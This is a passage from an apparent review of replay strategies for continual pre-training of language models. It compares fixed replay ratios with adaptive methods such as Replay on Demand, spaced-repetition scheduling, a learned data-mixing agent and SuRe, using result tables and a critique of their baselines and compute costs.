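| Old: web page | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.55 | 0.25 |
| Old: maths textbook | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Early in the run, both places go to legal text. Later, one goes to the web page and the other to the statute, which raises the replay ratio from 0% to 50%. The textbook never gets a place because the model has barely forgotten it.

In the real runs, the replay ratio started near zero and reached 19% to 32% towards the end. The reported whole-run averages were 16% to 24%, which is typical for a fixed ratio. The mix of old text was more unusual, because when a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on German, the kinds of old text it forgot most appeared in the batch up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the pool would imply.

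### Results against fixed ratios

Thede and Chen adapted Nemotron, a 12-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to legal or German text. Each run had a fixed total of about 12 billion tokens. Their measure of forgetting counts only the kinds of old text whose loss rose, so improvement on one kind can't offset forgetting on another.

| Run | Replay ratio | Domain loss | Rise in general loss | Fall in benchmark accuracy |
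|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 points |
| | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| | Replay on Demand (21%) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| | Replay on Demand (24%) | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 9B, German | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
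| | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | Replay on Demand (16%) | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

The paper's headline figure for legal text is a 43% cut in forgetting compared with 10% replay, which uses half as much old text. Compared with 20% replay, the method reduces the rise in general loss only from 0.082 to 0.071. The German result for Nemotron is stronger, since the method caused about as little forgetting as 32% replay and the model learned more German. Each setting had one run, and Thede and Chen warn against reading much into small differences.

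The fixed-ratio baselines are fairly well tuned. They cover three ratios for each domain, and the German runs also continued until they stopped improving, with up to 2.27 times as many tokens. They still didn't get a consistently better trade-off.

In another test, Thede and Chen held the replay ratio at the average that Replay on Demand had produced. Choosing the old passages by score instead of at random made little difference, but choosing the new passages by score lowered the domain loss. Forgetting fell substantially only when old and new passages competed for the same places, so most of that reduction seems to come from letting the ratio vary.

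The Qwen results are weaker. Qwen's training data aren't public, so Thede and Chen replayed Nemotron's instead. The method beat 17% replay on both losses but lost more benchmark accuracy, 6.1 points compared with 5.2. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, losing 10.7 points compared with 9.0. The gap was largest in reasoning and mathematics. Loss on substitute text is evidently a poor measure of what the model has forgotten, which limits the method for downloaded models.

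### The cost, and the weight that remains

A developer without a specialist has to train one, which took as many tokens as the main run in these experiments. Scoring adds two forward passes for every passage trained on, or about two-thirds of a run, because a training step takes roughly three times the compute of a forward pass. Storing the reference losses adds about another quarter of a run. Including the main run, the total is nearly three ordinary runs, about the same as a sweep of three fixed ratios. The sweep also gives the developer three trade-offs to choose from instead of the one that Replay on Demand gives.

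Smaller models can do some of this work. A 4-billion-parameter specialist worked about as well as a full-size one for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Thede and Chen also recorded the batches selected during a small model's run and trained a larger model on them in the same order. When a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron trained on batches from the 12-billion-parameter version, its general loss rose by 0.076, compared with 0.130 for 32% replay, though it lost slightly more benchmark accuracy. But the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so the smaller one probably needed more compute.

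The ranking also still weights old abilities against new ones, though implicitly. It treats a rise of 0.1 in the loss on an old passage as equal to 0.1 still to be learned on a new one. Thede and Chen calculate that an ideal learner, counting every token it had ever seen equally, would weight Nemotron's old data about 4,000 to 1 over the new data, which corresponds to a fixed replay ratio of 99.98%. Equal weights are therefore a practical choice, not a neutral one. They suggest that a developer could multiply one set of scores by a constant, but they didn't try it. A developer with a 3% limit on forgetting would have to find that constant by trial, much as they would have had to find the ratio.

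### Reviewing text like flashcards

*When to Review* adapts SuperMemo-2, an algorithm that schedules reviews for human learners. Each time the model trains on a passage, old or new, the method converts its perplexity on that passage into a grade from 0 to 5 and uses the grade to schedule the next review. A grade below 3 makes the passage due again at the next step. If a passage keeps getting a 4, the gaps between its reviews grow from 1 step to 6, 15, 38 and 95. Up to 20% of each batch goes to old passages that are due, and the rest goes to new ones.

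The grade depends only on perplexity and does not subtract a reference model's perplexity. A passage that is hard for any model to predict, such as a list of serial numbers, would keep being replayed however little the model had forgotten.

TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on recent changes to Wikipedia, with older articles as the old data. The tests were multiple-choice questions on each:

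| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| No replay | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| 20% replay, random | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| 20% replay, highest perplexity first | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| 20% replay, scheduled | 49.0% | about 20% |

Scheduling clearly kept old facts best, but its average over the two tests, 34.6%, is barely above the 33.7% the model scored before training. If the questions have four options, as in MMLU, guessing would score 25%. Many of these scores are lower than that, so the test may partly measure whether the model still answers in the right format.

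A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 77.6% of school maths problems before further training, 38.8% after training without replay, 76.7% with scheduled replay and 6.8% with random replay. Random replay has helped in nearly every other study, and each condition here had only one training run, so the 6.8% looks more like a failed run than a general property of random replay.

The schedule takes only 3.5% more time than random replay and 14.7% more than no replay. But it still requires choosing a ratio, and accuracy seems very sensitive to the choice. Accuracy on old facts was 23.6% at 5% replay, 49.6% at 20% and 23.4% at 35%. Results usually change smoothly across a sweep, so a peak this sharp is suspicious. The random baseline ran only at 20%, so the schedule wasn't compared with a tuned fixed ratio. The perplexity thresholds also need tuning. In a test on code, raising them all by half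 cut average accuracy from 22.6% to 5.1%.

### A small model that sets the mixture

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Agent*, trained a network of 2.1 million parameters to choose the mixture. At each of up to 80 points in a run, the network takes the mixtures used so far and the main model's scores on 500 general questions and 500 maths problems, and outputs the next mixture. They first ran 384 models of 50 million parameters each through randomly generated sequences of mixtures and recorded the scores. They then used reinforcement learning to train the network to choose mixtures that raised the two scores, weighted equally.

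They tested it on 3-billion-parameter models that had each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 10 billion tokens of maths as the new data. For the first model, the average benchmark scores were:

| Method | General | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.8 | 8.9 |
| No replay | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| Fixed mixture from *RegMix* | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| Rule that adds text from slow-learning domains | 50.7 | 29.2 |
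| Data Mixing Agent | 54.0 | 33.0 |

Averaged over all 12 benchmarks, the agent beat the fixed mixture by 3.0 points on this model and by about 1.7 on the two other models. The method in the fourth row is also adaptive, but it beat the fixed mixture on only one of the three models. Changing the mixture during a run therefore does not guarantee a better result.

The comparison also lacks a well-tuned fixed ratio. *RegMix* picked its mixture from 512 runs of smaller models, and nobody tested a range of ratios on the 3-billion-parameter models. Both methods used about 50% replay, far more than most developers do, and a fixed 25% might have been a stronger baseline. Scores also swung widely during the agent's run, with the general average going from 48.0 to 58.2 to 54.0 and the maths average from 33.0 to 23.1 to 33.0 between 12.8 and 19.9 billion tokens, so the final balance depends on when the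 run stops.

The agent starts with mostly old text, then raises the share of maths, and finally brings some old text back. Replay on Demand instead starts with mostly new text. This may be because the agent learned from small models trained from scratch, which gain a lot from general text early on, whereas a finished model has not yet forgotten anything that old text could restore.

The 384 small runs took 1,996 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 1,892 for the main run. That compute is justified only if the developer reuses the agent, as Yang and colleagues did for other models and for code, without retraining it. On code it averaged 46.3, compared with 44.9 for *RegMix*, but general scores fell below their starting level. The reward's equal weights set the balance of old and new. Changing them would mean retraining the agent, which takes under 10 minutes because the recorded scores can be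 reused.

A related approach keeps the mixture fixed and changes the weight of each kind of text in the loss. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) weights each domain by one over the square root of its current loss, so a domain with a quarter of another's loss gets twice the weight. For a model trained from scratch on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, this came close to the best-known fixed weights without a sweep. The rule would need to change for replay, because a low loss on old text doesn't show whether that loss has risen.

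### Which old examples to replay

Which old examples are replayed should matter more when there is little replay, because a large random sample will already include most of what the model is likely to forget. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, tested this by fine-tuning a T5 model on 15 text-classification tasks in turn. They kept 300 old examples, chosen either at random or by highest loss, and varied how many they replayed for each new one. They also ran both versions with a second copy of the model, whose weights are a moving average of the trained weights, to smooth out abrupt changes.

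| Old to new examples | Replay ratio | Random | Highest loss | Gain | Gain with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 33% | 73.35% | 74.22% | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 72.26% | 73.00% | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 69.10% | 70.70% | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| 1:16 | 6% | 66.62% | 68.36% | 1.74 | 1.08 |

Without averaging, the gain from choosing which examples to replay roughly doubles as replay becomes scarce. With averaging, the gain is smallest at 6% replay. (The paper's text gives a gain of 2.48 points there, but its table gives 1.08.) The evidence for the idea is mixed, and the amount of replay mattered far more than the choice of examples. Reducing replay from 33% to 6% lowered performance by 6 to 7 points, however the examples were chosen.

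The advantage also disappeared in a small continual pre-training test on five academic subjects, where average perplexity was 15.72 with the highest-loss examples and 15.66 with random ones. Adding averaged weights lowered perplexity to 11.63, but no run combined averaged weights with random examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of examples. Picking only the hardest text may also narrow what the model reviews, and wide coverage worked better in the experiments with invented biographies.
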